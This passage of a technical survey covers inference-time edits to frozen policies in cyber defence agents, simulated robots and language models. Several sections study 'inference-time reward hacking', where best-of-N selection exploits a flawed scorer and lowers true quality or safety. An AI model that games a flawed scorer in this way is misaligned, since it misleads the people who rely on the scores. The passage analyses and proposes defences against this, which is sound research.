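*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same arithmetic mixture to simulated cyber defence. An attacker tries to take over computers on a network, and the trained agent removes malware and restores machines. The agent's reward is at most zero and falls as the attacker succeeds, but it leaves out attacks on certain critical servers. The edit mixes in a second policy that protects those servers. A formula scores the defensive actions, so the experiment doesn't depend on a learned classifier.

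The researchers compared this with retraining the agent using a bonus for protecting the servers. These are the results when the aim was to keep all the critical servers available. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on them:

| Agent | Reward, 16 computers | Damage, 16 computers | Reward, 61 computers | Damage, 61 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
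| Edited, w = 0.5 | −1,947 | 0.15 | −17,833 | 0.14 |
| Edited, w = 1 | −5,492 | 0.09 | −47,764 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with bonus | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |
| Edited only when needed | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |
| Takes no defensive action | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |

On the small network, retraining did better on both measures, as it did in the text games. On the large one, the retrained agent did not learn to protect the servers at all. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too sparse for the agent to learn from as the number of possible states and actions grew. An edit avoids this problem because the protective policy needs no training.

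But the edit succeeded on the large network only with heavy losses. At w = 0.5, the agent's losses were nearly twice those of an agent that took no defensive action, and at w = 1 they were about five times as large. An owner would have to value those servers far above the rest of the network to accept such losses.

The researchers' main measure of alignment exaggerates the advantage of editing over retraining. It is the share of steps on which the agent picks a protective action, so an agent edited with w = 0.5 scores about 0.5 almost automatically. When the aim was confidentiality on the large network, the edited agent scored 0.50 and the retrained one 0.06, but damage was similar, at 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. The retrained agent also kept slightly more reward (−4,028 compared with −4,560), and its few protective actions seem to have been well timed.

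The agent "edited only when needed" follows a new rule that sets w to 1 when the agent observes that a relevant server has been attacked and to 0 otherwise. Against an attacker that ignored the critical servers, this agent's reward on the small network was −724, almost the same as the unedited agent's −729. A constant w = 0.5 gave −817 and a constant w = 1 gave −2,974. The rule therefore avoids most of the loss of reward from editing when the critical servers are not being attacked, but it responds only after an attack has succeeded.

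A text-game agent could switch sooner, because the classifier rates each action before the agent takes it. The program could use the trained policy unchanged unless the classifier flagged an available action. This would avoid random choices in harmless scenes, but neither study tested it.

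## Simulated walking robots with a frozen controller

A walking robot sets a force at every joint many times a second, whereas the agents in text games and simulated networks picked from short lists of actions. A fall also often ends the run. Hossain and colleagues tested geometric mixtures on simulated walking robots by combining a frozen controller with a second policy they had trained for a new goal.

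### Weighting each policy by its precision

For each joint, both policies give a Gaussian distribution over forces, with mean μ and variance σ². The *precision* is 1/σ², so a policy that outputs nearly the same force every time in a given state has high precision. Let P be the frozen controller's precision and R the second policy's.

The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola that peaks at the mean and is steeper when the precision is higher. A geometric mixture adds the two logarithms with weights 1 − w and w, and the sum of two parabolas is another parabola. Its peak, the mean of the edited policy, is

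[(1 − w) P μ(frozen) + w R μ(second)] / [(1 − w) P + w R].

The denominator is the edited policy's precision.

Hossain and colleagues point out that the KL-penalised score formula, which researchers had treated as a separate method, gives the same controller when the score is the logarithm of the second policy's probabilities and β = (1 − w)/w. The two resulting distributions differ only by a power, which changes a Gaussian's width but not its peak, and these robots always execute the mean. On 5,000 recorded states per task, the two methods' movements agreed to within two millionths.

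Even differences that small can change a simulated run, because a slightly different step leads to a slightly different posture, and the differences grow with each step. In a later set of harder tasks, the two methods' returns differed by 95 points on average and by 696 in the worst case, although the controllers were mathematically identical. Small gains and losses in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between methods.

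### Four tasks and three goals

The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah", all in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hossain and colleagues trained each controller to imitate recorded runs, then froze it. Three of the four main tasks used recordings of moderately skilled controllers, and the fourth used partly expert recordings of the hopper.

The original reward adds up forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying upright. The researchers created three new goals by changing the weights on these parts:

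| Goal | Forward speed | Effort | Staying upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Efficient | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The second policy takes the goal as an extra input. It learned from the same recordings, with more weight on the movements that served the goal. The researchers ran 25 episodes for each of 13 controller settings in each of the 12 combinations of task and goal, for a total of 3,900.

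The paper reports that editing helped in 4 combinations, tied in 5 and hurt in 3. The gains were between 55 and 144 points. The losses were 291, 878 and 2,030 points, all under the speed goal. The frozen controllers were imitating robots that already ran fast, so they had little to gain under this goal.

The count favors editing because it uses the best-performing edit in each combination, chosen after the results were known, whereas an owner has to choose beforehand. With the strength fixed at w = 0.5, the edited controller beat the frozen one in 2 of the 12 combinations and did worse in the other 10. Its average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen controller.

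Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing w by setting a budget for the KL divergence from the frozen controller. On the half-cheetah, this came close to the best available strength, but they judged it by a learned estimate of return instead of simulated runs. The frozen controller and all the strengths they compared scored within about 2% of one another on that estimate.

### A bad second policy

The edit did better in a robustness test. Hossain and colleagues damaged the second policy in several ways and compared the precision-weighted edit with plain averaging, which takes the midpoint between the two policies' proposed movements. Plain averaging differs from an arithmetic mixture, in which one policy or the other acts at each step. The frozen controller's average return was 1,411.

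| Second policy | Acting alone | Plain averaging | Precision-weighted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Trained, then noise added to its parameters | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

With a random second policy, the edited robot walked as well as the unedited one. It scored 89 points higher, but this difference is probably noise, since a random network contains no information about the goal and each combination was run for only nine episodes.

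The protection comes from the random policy's low precision. Suppose the frozen controller outputs a mean force of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the random policy outputs a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Their precisions are 400 and 1. At w = 0.5 the edited force is 0.8 × 400/401, or 0.798, so the random policy has almost no effect. Plain averaging would give 0.4.

However, precision measures how narrow a policy's proposals are, and a narrow proposal can be wrong. If the second policy in this example also had a standard deviation of 0.05, the precision-weighted force would be 0.4, the same as under plain averaging. The noisy policy more than halved the return and did far more damage than the random one, probably because adding a little noise to a trained network can spoil its means while leaving its variances small. The method protects only against second policies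 whose proposals are spread out, although Hossain and colleagues call it a safety layer for untrustworthy ones.

### Controllers with more to lose

Hossain and colleagues then tried five edit strengths on six more demanding tasks. In three of them, the frozen controllers had learned from partly expert recordings. These were the results in those three, measured by the original reward whatever the new goal was:

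| Robot and goal | Frozen | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | Second policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, speed | 4,796 | −534 | −447 | −395 | −334 |
| Half-cheetah, balanced | 4,796 | 4,417 | 3,922 | 2,968 | 3,002 |
| Half-cheetah, efficient | 4,796 | 4,359 | 3,586 | 3,434 | 2,598 |
| Hopper, speed | 1,469 | 286 | 128 | 110 | 46 |
| Hopper, balanced | 1,469 | 1,114 | 283 | 141 | 140 |
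| Hopper, efficient | 1,469 | 1,031 | 1,619 | 2,562 | 1,701 |
| Walker, speed | 4,920 | 78 | 62 | 399 | −16 |
| Walker, balanced | 4,920 | 3,422 | 128 | 97 | 297 |
| Walker, efficient | 4,920 | 3,333 | 3,596 | 1,794 | 216 |

The edit hurt performance in eight of the nine combinations at four of the strengths, and in all nine at the weakest strength, w = 0.1. These counts come from the paper's table; its text reports harm in all nine at every strength. Under the speed goal, an edit of w = 0.1 cut the walker's return from 4,920 to 78.

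The edited walker's return was only 78, so it must have fallen almost immediately, because the frozen walker earned about five points per step over 1,000 steps. Some loss is natural, since an efficient robot should move more slowly and earn less of the original reward, but slower movement can't explain a return that low.

Walking leaves little room for error. If a joint moves slightly too far, the robot lands in a different posture, and the next movement has to correct for it. A policy trained to imitate smooth, skilled walking has few stumbles in its training data, so it may respond badly to an unfamiliar posture and make the next one worse. This is the same drift that the penalty in the return bounds allows for, and in walking it can end the run within a second or so. Combining two good policies can also produce a bad gait. If one is about to step with the left leg and the other with the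 right, a compromise between them may produce neither step.

Under the speed goal, the half-cheetah ran backward at every strength, much as it did when the second policy acted alone. Falling doesn't explain this, because the half-cheetah's episodes don't end early. The second policy may have been so precise that it dominated the combined action. If its standard deviation in the earlier example were 0.02, its precision would be 2,500. At w = 0.1 it would then supply 250 of the total precision of 610, or 41%, and the edited force would fall from 0.8 to 0.47. Hossain and colleagues describe a policy at this strength as "90% frozen", which is accurate only if both policies are equally precise.

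All three second policies for the speed goal were nearly useless on their own, and the edits that used them produced the worst collapses. The damage therefore came from poor second policies as well as fragile controllers. A much weaker edit might have been harmless, but the researchers tested no values of w between 0 and 0.1.

They attribute the losses to an "actor-competence ceiling": a controller already near the best possible return has no room to improve. This explanation fits the walker and the half-cheetah better than the hopper, whose return was only 1,469 before editing and rose to 2,562 after the strongest edit under the efficient goal.

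Gentle edits did less harm to less skilled controllers. In the other three tasks, where the recordings came from robots that were still learning, editing hurt in eight of nine combinations at w = 0.9 but in only two at w = 0.1, and the other seven were ties. The weakest case was a frozen controller for a maze task, which never reached its goal with or without edits.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

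All of Hossain and colleagues' frozen controllers learned by imitating recordings rather than from reward, so their fragility may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Those policies encounter their own mistakes during training, and many training methods add random movements that they have to recover from.

Wang and colleagues started from MuJoCo controllers trained by reinforcement learning and edited them with the same look-ahead planning that they used on the racing agent GT Sophy. They also trained new controllers from the start on the old and new rewards combined. The last column compares the edit's gain in combined reward with the gain from that training:

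| Robot | New aim | Original reward, before → after | New reward, before → after | Share of retraining's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Spare one joint | 2,450 → 2,179 | −1,449 → −242 | 81% |
| Swimmer | Spare one joint | 346 → 276 | −591 → −336 | 77% |
| Hopper | Jump higher | 3,575 → 3,548 | 3,678 → 3,815 | 19% |
| Ant | Also move sideways | 6,177 → 5,985 | 157 → 862 | 48% |

These are averages over 500 episodes, and no robot's performance collapsed. The hopper is the clearest evidence that high skill alone doesn't make a controller impossible to edit, because it was far more skilled than Hossain and colleagues' hopper and still lost less than 1% of its original reward.

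The look-ahead probably helped. A sequence that topples the robot soon reaches states where the trained policy assigns very low probability to the simulated movements, so the program gives that sequence a low score. The candidates also include the trained policy's own unedited sequence. A precision-weighted average has no such check because it computes each movement without predicting what will follow. But the new aims were also fairly mild, and for the hopper the edit achieved little of what retraining could.

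The original skill was sometimes lost in retraining. The retrained swimmer barely swam, earning an original reward of 2, because staying still was the easiest way to spare the joint. The edited swimmer kept 80% of its original reward. Someone who wants the old behaviour with a small change might prefer the edited swimmer, even though its combined reward was lower.

On GT Sophy, the edit reduced the time steps spent off the track from 93 to 9 per lap but raised lap times from 117.8 to 123.3 seconds. After about 100 laps of additional data had improved the physics model, the car spent 4 steps per lap off the track and took 122.9 seconds. A policy that Wang and colleagues trained for the same purpose over 80,000 laps almost never left the track but took 130 seconds per lap. When they removed the term that favours the trained policy's likely actions, the edited car went off at the first corner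 and couldn't complete a lap.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the controller's value function, which estimates future return, to the end of each simulated sequence. This version, which used the original reward directly in place of the trained policy's probabilities, earned less combined reward than their main method on all four robots. The value function covers only the original reward, so it leaves out any progress toward the new aim after the simulation ends.

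### Following the slope of a value function

Planning requires a model of the robot's physics. A simpler edit shifts each action slightly in the direction that raises a critic's Q-value fastest. For a Gaussian policy, this follows from the score formula. If the Q-value rises by k for each extra unit of force, multiplying the Gaussian by e^(ka/β), where a is the force, moves its mean by σ²k/β and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged.

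Hossain and colleagues included this edit as a comparison. It beat the frozen controller in 3 of the 12 main combinations and scored more than 100 points below it in 7. They suggest that the critic was accurate for movements like those in its data, but that following its slope led the robots to movements outside that data.

A critic trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions did better than mixing in the second policy. On the partly expert walker, it kept the original return at 4,974 or more under the balanced and efficient goals, slightly above the frozen controller's 4,920. Under the speed goal, the return fell to 3,293, still far above the 62 to 399 from mixing. So some edits preserved the return of even this controller, depending on the direction in which they changed its behavior.

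Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, had earlier applied the idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. Their method, on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), takes one line of code:

new action = old action + step size × slope of the Q-value.

OPEX uses the same step size whether the policy's confidence is high or low. On eight simulated tasks, it often improved return, sometimes by a wide margin. It also often did better than sampling several actions and taking the one with the highest Q-value.

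The edit could help because training had left some of the critic's information unused. A common way to train such a controller is to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly. This keeps the controller within the range of the recorded actions, even if the critic rates an action outside that range more highly. Park and colleagues also found that the controllers' main weakness was in unfamiliar states. When they let the controllers practise further, errors often fell in the states the robots visited but hardly changed in the recorded states.

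OPEX optimized for the same reward that the controllers had been trained on. It therefore helped complete their training, which is easier than changing their goal.

How much OPEX helps also depends on whether the critic still suits the robot's surroundings. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, trained simulated four-legged and humanoid robots on flat ground, then tested them on rough or slippery ground and with weights attached. They report that OPEX was ineffective on rocky terrain. Their own method uses the frozen critic to update the controller's parameters from a memory of recent observations, so it counts as further training, not a post-hoc edit. It recovered some of the lost performance, so the critic must still have held some information that was useful on the new ground, even though adjusting one action at a time didn't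 exploit it.

### Why the slope can mislead

A critic can score every recorded action correctly and still have a misleading slope. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *RetraQ*, using actions with two components, u and v. If every recorded action has v = 0, critics that compute u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v fit the data equally well, but following the slope upward raises v with the first critic and lowers it with the second.

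One solution is to use the critic only for ranking. *SWAP* (2026) draws candidate movements for a humanoid from a frozen policy and uses a learned Q-function to help choose one that avoids collisions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with a frozen controller trained by imitation. Both use best-of-N sampling, which takes a lot of computation when good movements are rare.

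Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use the critic's slope earlier, while the policy is still forming the movement. Their frozen policy was also trained by imitation and, like the one Ning and colleagues steered, refines noise into a movement in steps. The critic was not trained on half-finished movements, so its slope is unreliable for them. At each step, the program therefore quickly predicts the finished movement and uses the critic's slope at that prediction to steer the refinement.

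On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, this clearly beat adjusting only the finished movement, as OPEX does. It also did slightly better than the best of five methods that train the policy to maximise Q-values using the same critic. Best-of-16 matched it but needed far more computation. In this setting, an edit could replace the final stage of training, although the critic still needed training on a large set of recordings.

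Liu and colleagues use the frozen policy to correct the slope. Their policy can turn a slightly noisy movement into a plausible one, so it contains information about which directions of change are plausible. They remove most of the slope's component in other directions, take a step and then have the policy clean up the result. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar filter and did better without it. This may be because they applied it from the first steps, when the predicted movement is still rough, while Liu and colleagues apply it to finished movements.

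Liu and colleagues also tested their edit on a real robot that had to insert a plug. To train the critic, they replayed attempts up to a critical moment, varied the next movement slightly and recorded whether the attempt succeeded, so that they could attribute differences in outcome to that movement. The edit acted only at such moments. With the policy's parameters frozen, it raised the success rate from 55.0% to 76.7%. When they instead used the corrected movements to train the policy on the robot, the success rate reached 98.3% within 30 minutes and 100% within an hour.

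## Experiments with deliberately flawed scores

Several of the edits described so far went wrong because of scorer errors, such as a classifier's false alarms or a critic's misleading gradient. Researchers usually had to infer those errors from the bad results. A more controlled test starts with an accurate scorer and adds only an error of known kind and size. Most such tests use best-of-N, which draws N candidates from the trained policy and picks the one with the highest score.

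### Best-of-N as a reweighted policy

Best-of-N never computes new probabilities, but its choices follow a reweighted version of the trained policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the formula. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than action a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, best-of-N picks a when every draw scores no higher than a and at least one draw is a itself. The probability of this is

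p(a) = F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N.

Suppose a scorer for the warehouse walkway ranks going round first, waiting second and cutting across last:

| Action | Trained policy (N = 1) | N = 5 | N = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.0004 |
| Wait | 0.090 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Go round | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.529 |

With five draws, the robot still usually cuts across, because all five draws are often the same action. With 75 draws, it is 53 times as likely as the trained policy to go round.

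Researchers often calculate the KL divergence from the edited policy to the trained one as ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.3 nats at N = 75. The derivation replaces each candidate's score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. If draws never repeat, the winner's percentile has density N u^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that density gives the formula. But draws can repeat, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then only an upper limit. With two equally likely outcomes, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N is. At the walkway, the divergence is 2.9 nats for N = 75. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to continuous outputs, such as robot movements.

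The limit applies to each choice, so a robot that makes 40 such choices in an episode can move up to 133 nats away from its trained policy.

*Soft best-of-N* also draws N candidates, but picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/β), where β = (1 − w)/w as in the score formula. At w = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the method reproduces the trained policy, and at w = 1 it becomes ordinary best-of-N. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the method at w = 0.5 picks them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This lets w set the edit strength separately from N, whereas in ordinary best-of-N a larger N also means a stronger edit.

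### Why extra candidates favour overrated ones

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-N suffers from the "winner's curse". The winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value, because the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who made the largest error. Similarly, a best-of-N candidate can win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a larger N gives more chances for a large overestimate.

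Suppose a scorer is right about 99% of candidates, whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worthless, but it mistakenly gives them the highest scores. If the highest-scoring of N candidates is selected, the chance of selecting a worthless one is about 5% at N = 5 and 53% at N = 75. The average quality of the selected candidate rises from about 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.82 at N = 10, then falls to 0.46 at N = 75, which is worse than no selection. The scorer would still be 99% accurate in a test on typical candidates.

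Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the average squared error in the scores of the answers it selects is at most N times the average over the trained policy's answers. The typical error can therefore grow by a factor of √N. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.05 could reach 0.43 at N = 75. The full bound also has a term that shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss grows roughly in proportion to √N, so a better analysis couldn't remove the √N term.

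### When quality must rise and then fall

Khalaf and colleagues define *inference-time reward hacking* as a fall in true quality when a stronger edit keeps raising the score and the KL divergence. This definition is broader than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, who required the result to be worse than the unedited policy. Under the newer definition, an edit can count as reward hacking even if it improves on the unedited policy.

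Their main theorem says that as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold that generally. For example, suppose the only good candidates are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good one rises from about 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, falls to 5% at N = 50, and rises again to 63% at N = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

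Suppose quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls. Best-of-N must then improve quality at first and later reduce it if two conditions hold:

- Quality is positively correlated with the score's percentile among the trained policy's own outputs. This makes the better-scoring of two draws better on average than a single draw.
- Quality falls with the score among the very highest-scoring outputs. A large enough N selects almost entirely from these.

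Khalaf and colleagues use a slightly different test, which checks whether quality rises with the score at the very bottom of the ranking and falls at the very top. A rise at the bottom doesn't show that extra draws help, because if quality starts to fall just above the bottom, even a second draw makes the result worse.

In their illustration, quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile of the score. On a scale where that peak is 1, average quality is 0.19 at N = 1, 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, and 0.33 at N = 75. The edit still improves average quality at N = 75, but most of the gain is gone.

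### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

The best N depends on true quality, which the owner normally can't measure for every candidate. HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, uses a one-time sample of outputs for which both the score and the true quality are known. The true quality might come from a judge that is too slow or expensive to use all the time. The program converts the scores to percentiles and solves

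average of [quality × (1/N + ln u)] = 0,

where the average is over the outputs that best-of-N would select. The left side is the rate at which average quality changes with N, so it is zero at the peak. In the illustration above, HedgeTune finds the right N.

N has to be a whole number, so ordinary best-of-N can't be adjusted finely. *Best-of-Poisson* instead draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, and takes the highest-scoring. The owner can set μ to any positive value. When the scores are percentiles, the method comes very close to the ideal distribution from the score formula. For the same average score, its KL divergence from the trained policy is at most 0.007 nats larger than the ideal distribution's. This makes it useful for language models, where the exact formula is impractical. HedgeTune can set μ, or the edit strength in soft best-of-N,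 in a similar way. For soft best-of-N, though, the theorem doesn't guarantee a single peak, and Khalaf and colleagues report that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

The researchers had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true quality. They then built a flawed scorer that matched those scores except among the best summaries, whose order it reversed. When best-of-N used the flawed scorer to choose among N summaries, the true quality of its choice rose with N and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, a tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

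This deliberate error is fairly mild, because when only the top 5% is in reverse order, the summary with the highest flawed score is still better than about 95% of the others. The experiment can therefore show best-of-N results declining after a peak, but even a large N could hardly do worse than no selection.

Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. With some of these small models, true quality rose and then fell, and tuning found the peak. Others always disagreed with the larger model, and it was then best to leave the trained policy unedited. An owner would need the sample to discover this, since the scores alone would not be enough.

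### Limiting trust in high scores

Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that doesn't require choosing the right number of candidates, N. It penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. Each candidate's weight is proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, and candidates below the threshold get zero weight. Because the weights grow linearly, one extremely high score has less influence than under the exponential formula. For a fixed penalty, they prove that quality stays above a minimum however many candidates the program draws.

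They tested the rule on school maths problems with the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 answers per problem. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the unedited model:

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
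| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The rule prevented the loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the best two. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the researchers tuned its penalty but kept N at the maximum for best-of-N. Many of the differences on their other tests were not statistically significant.

A different approach is to learn how far to trust each source of information. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give an answer y a probability proportional to

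(trained model's probability of y)^a × e^(b × score of y).

Setting *a* above 1 makes the trained model more decisive, which is called tempering, and *b* controls how strongly the score influences the choice. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". Such a pool can include any number of models and scorers. It generalises the geometric mixture by dropping the requirement that the exponents be positive and sum to one, so no single edit strength *w* describes it. The program finds the weights by gradually adjusting them to raise the expected number of correct choices on a small set of questions with known answers. It can then apply them with soft best-of-*N*, whose error relative to the intended distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

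The planted-error test paired a model that answers multiple-choice science questions about images with an artificial scorer that chose the wrong answer at a set rate. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most probable answer. Following the scorer alone gave whatever accuracy the researchers had set. SLOP, calibrated on 200 questions, generally did better than either. When the scorer was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the fitted b was negative, because a scorer that is reliably wrong still helps to rule answers out. HedgeTune is essentially SLOP with a = 1 and b at least zero, so it can only ignore such a scorer.

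SLOP also combined four language models on school maths problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and the probabilities all four assigned to each answer served as scores. With the weakest writer, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the most successful version of best-of-N. With the strongest writer, the two methods were about equal, at 84.3% for SLOP and 84.5% for best-of-N.

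Adding scorers helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the simple statistical model that Wang and colleagues analyse, ten independent scorers that are each right 69% of the time would together be right 94% of the time. If the scorers' errors instead had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would together be right only 75% of the time, and adding more scorers could not raise that above 76%.

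### A robot arm and three flawed simulators

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a scorer for a simulated robot arm. They controlled the arm with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model had already received further training for *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks require the arm to grasp objects properly and stay clear of obstacles and simulated human hands. They kept this policy frozen throughout.

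The experiments used 60 tasks (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty), each run ten times per setting. At each decision, the policy proposes up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicts the next five time steps for each one and scores it, half for safety and half for progress. The arm carries out the highest-scoring movement for five steps, then the process repeats, for up to 200 steps.

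The perfect scorer used the same simulator that ran the experiment. The researchers then made three flawed versions:

- **Position noise** added a random error to the predicted position of each object, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction.
- **Under-response** made the simulated arm react too weakly to commands.
- **Over-response** made it react too strongly.

These errors affected only the scores. The chosen movements always ran in the accurate simulator, so the researchers could compare each predicted score with the true one. "Safe completion" means that the arm finished the task without breaking any safety rule:

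| Scorer | N | Safe completion (%) | Runs with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8 | 10.3 |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8 | 4.5 |
| Under-response | 75 | 48.7 | 7.8 |
| Over-response | 75 | 47.8 | 9.5 |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of the three flawed scorers | 75 | 47.0 | 9.1 |

On average, the flawed scorers did at least as well as no selection. They kept about half of the perfect scorer's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. Some violations remained even with the perfect scorer, probably because it looked only five steps ahead and could accept a violation if it came with enough progress.

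Position noise had the worst effect, partly because of the scoring rule. A movement earns the maximum score for approaching an object if it brings the gripper 8 cm closer, and the typical error in a single coordinate is larger than that. The highest-scoring of 75 candidates is therefore often one whose error makes it appear to have moved a long way. At N = 75, the selected movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 and an average true score of 0.020.

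### Tasks where more candidates did harm

The averages conceal some tasks in which extra candidates made things worse. Khattar and colleagues picked out these examples after seeing the results:

| Tasks | Planted error | N | Safe completion (%) | Runs with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, hardest level | Over-response | 30 → 75 | 82 → 70 | 10 → 18 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Over-response | 30 → 50 | 34 → 14 | 4 → 16 |
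| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Placing a banana | Under-response | 5 → 50 | 60 → 20 | 40 → 80 |

Each figure in the first two rows comes from 50 runs, and each figure in the last two comes from only ten. In the human-safety group, violations rose from 5 runs to 9, which could easily be chance, especially since the group was chosen for showing the effect. The researchers also report results from 18 runs per task, where safe completion fell from 77% to 64% and violations rose from 13% to 20%. The pattern for obstacle avoidance was weaker with the larger number of runs. Results in other groups fell and then recovered, or changed little.

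The human-safety result also doesn't fit the usual description of reward hacking, because the average predicted score fell between N = 30 and N = 75. More candidates can't lower the best score available at any one moment, so the arm must have been reaching different situations. The frying-pan task is the clearest example of hacking. Between N = 5 and N = 75 with position noise, the average predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed the task, although its success rate reached 100% with a perfect scorer.

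### Missed unsafe choices

A scorer can choose an unsafe movement in two ways. It may predict the violation but still choose the movement because it makes enough progress. Giving safety more weight prevents this. Or it may fail to predict the violation, which Khattar and colleagues call a *missed unsafe choice*.

To isolate missed unsafe choices, they applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from the position-noise runs. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then takes the one with the most predicted progress, so any unsafe movement it selects is one the predictions missed. On 40 of the tasks, the number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. With the original scoring, missed unsafe choices also rose with N for the other two errors, from 17 to 50 with under-response and from 16 to 42 with over-response.

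Suppose 5% of candidate movements would touch a person's hand and the scorer misses one in ten of them. Then 0.5% of all candidates are unsafe but scored as safe. A set of five candidates has a 2.5% chance of containing at least one of these, and a set of 75 has a 31% chance. If the shortest route to an object passes close to the hand, such a movement may score highest for progress and therefore be selected.

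No filter that relies on the same predictions can catch these movements, because those predictions rate them as safe. A shield built from the same faulty model would also allow them. Catching them requires a source of information with different errors, such as a distance sensor or a second simulator whose errors are independent of the model's.

Part of the increase under position noise may come from how Khattar and colleagues counted decisions. They left out those where the strict rule had no acceptable candidate, which happened 268 times at N = 5 and never at N = 50 or above, so the counts for larger sets include more of the difficult situations. With five candidates, sometimes none looks safe, and a robot could then stop or ask for help. With 75, at least one always looks safe, which is dangerous because the prediction may be especially likely to be wrong in those difficult situations.

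### Softer selection and recalibration

Khattar and colleagues then kept N at 75 and tried soft best-of-N, dividing the scores by their typical spread so that w would mean about the same for each scorer. They tested four strengths between w = 0.33 and w = 0.94. The table gives the settings they highlight:

| Planted error | Safe completion, hard → soft (%) | Violations, hard → soft (%) | w |
|---|---|---|---|
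| Under-response | 48.7 → 53.0 | 7.8 → 5.2 | 0.94 |
| Over-response | 47.8 → 52.2 | 9.5 → 7.2 | 0.89 |
| Position noise | 44.5 → 45.8 | 9.8 → 8.2 | 0.67 |

Softer selection helped with all three errors, though least with position noise. Chance could explain much of these small improvements, and the researchers found the best strength for each error only by testing. Making the edit much weaker (w = 0.33) lost most of the gain. With under-response, soft selection led to slightly more safe completions than the perfect scorer with hard selection. That may also be chance, but some randomness could help because a scorer that looks only five steps ahead doesn't always rank the best long-term movement first.

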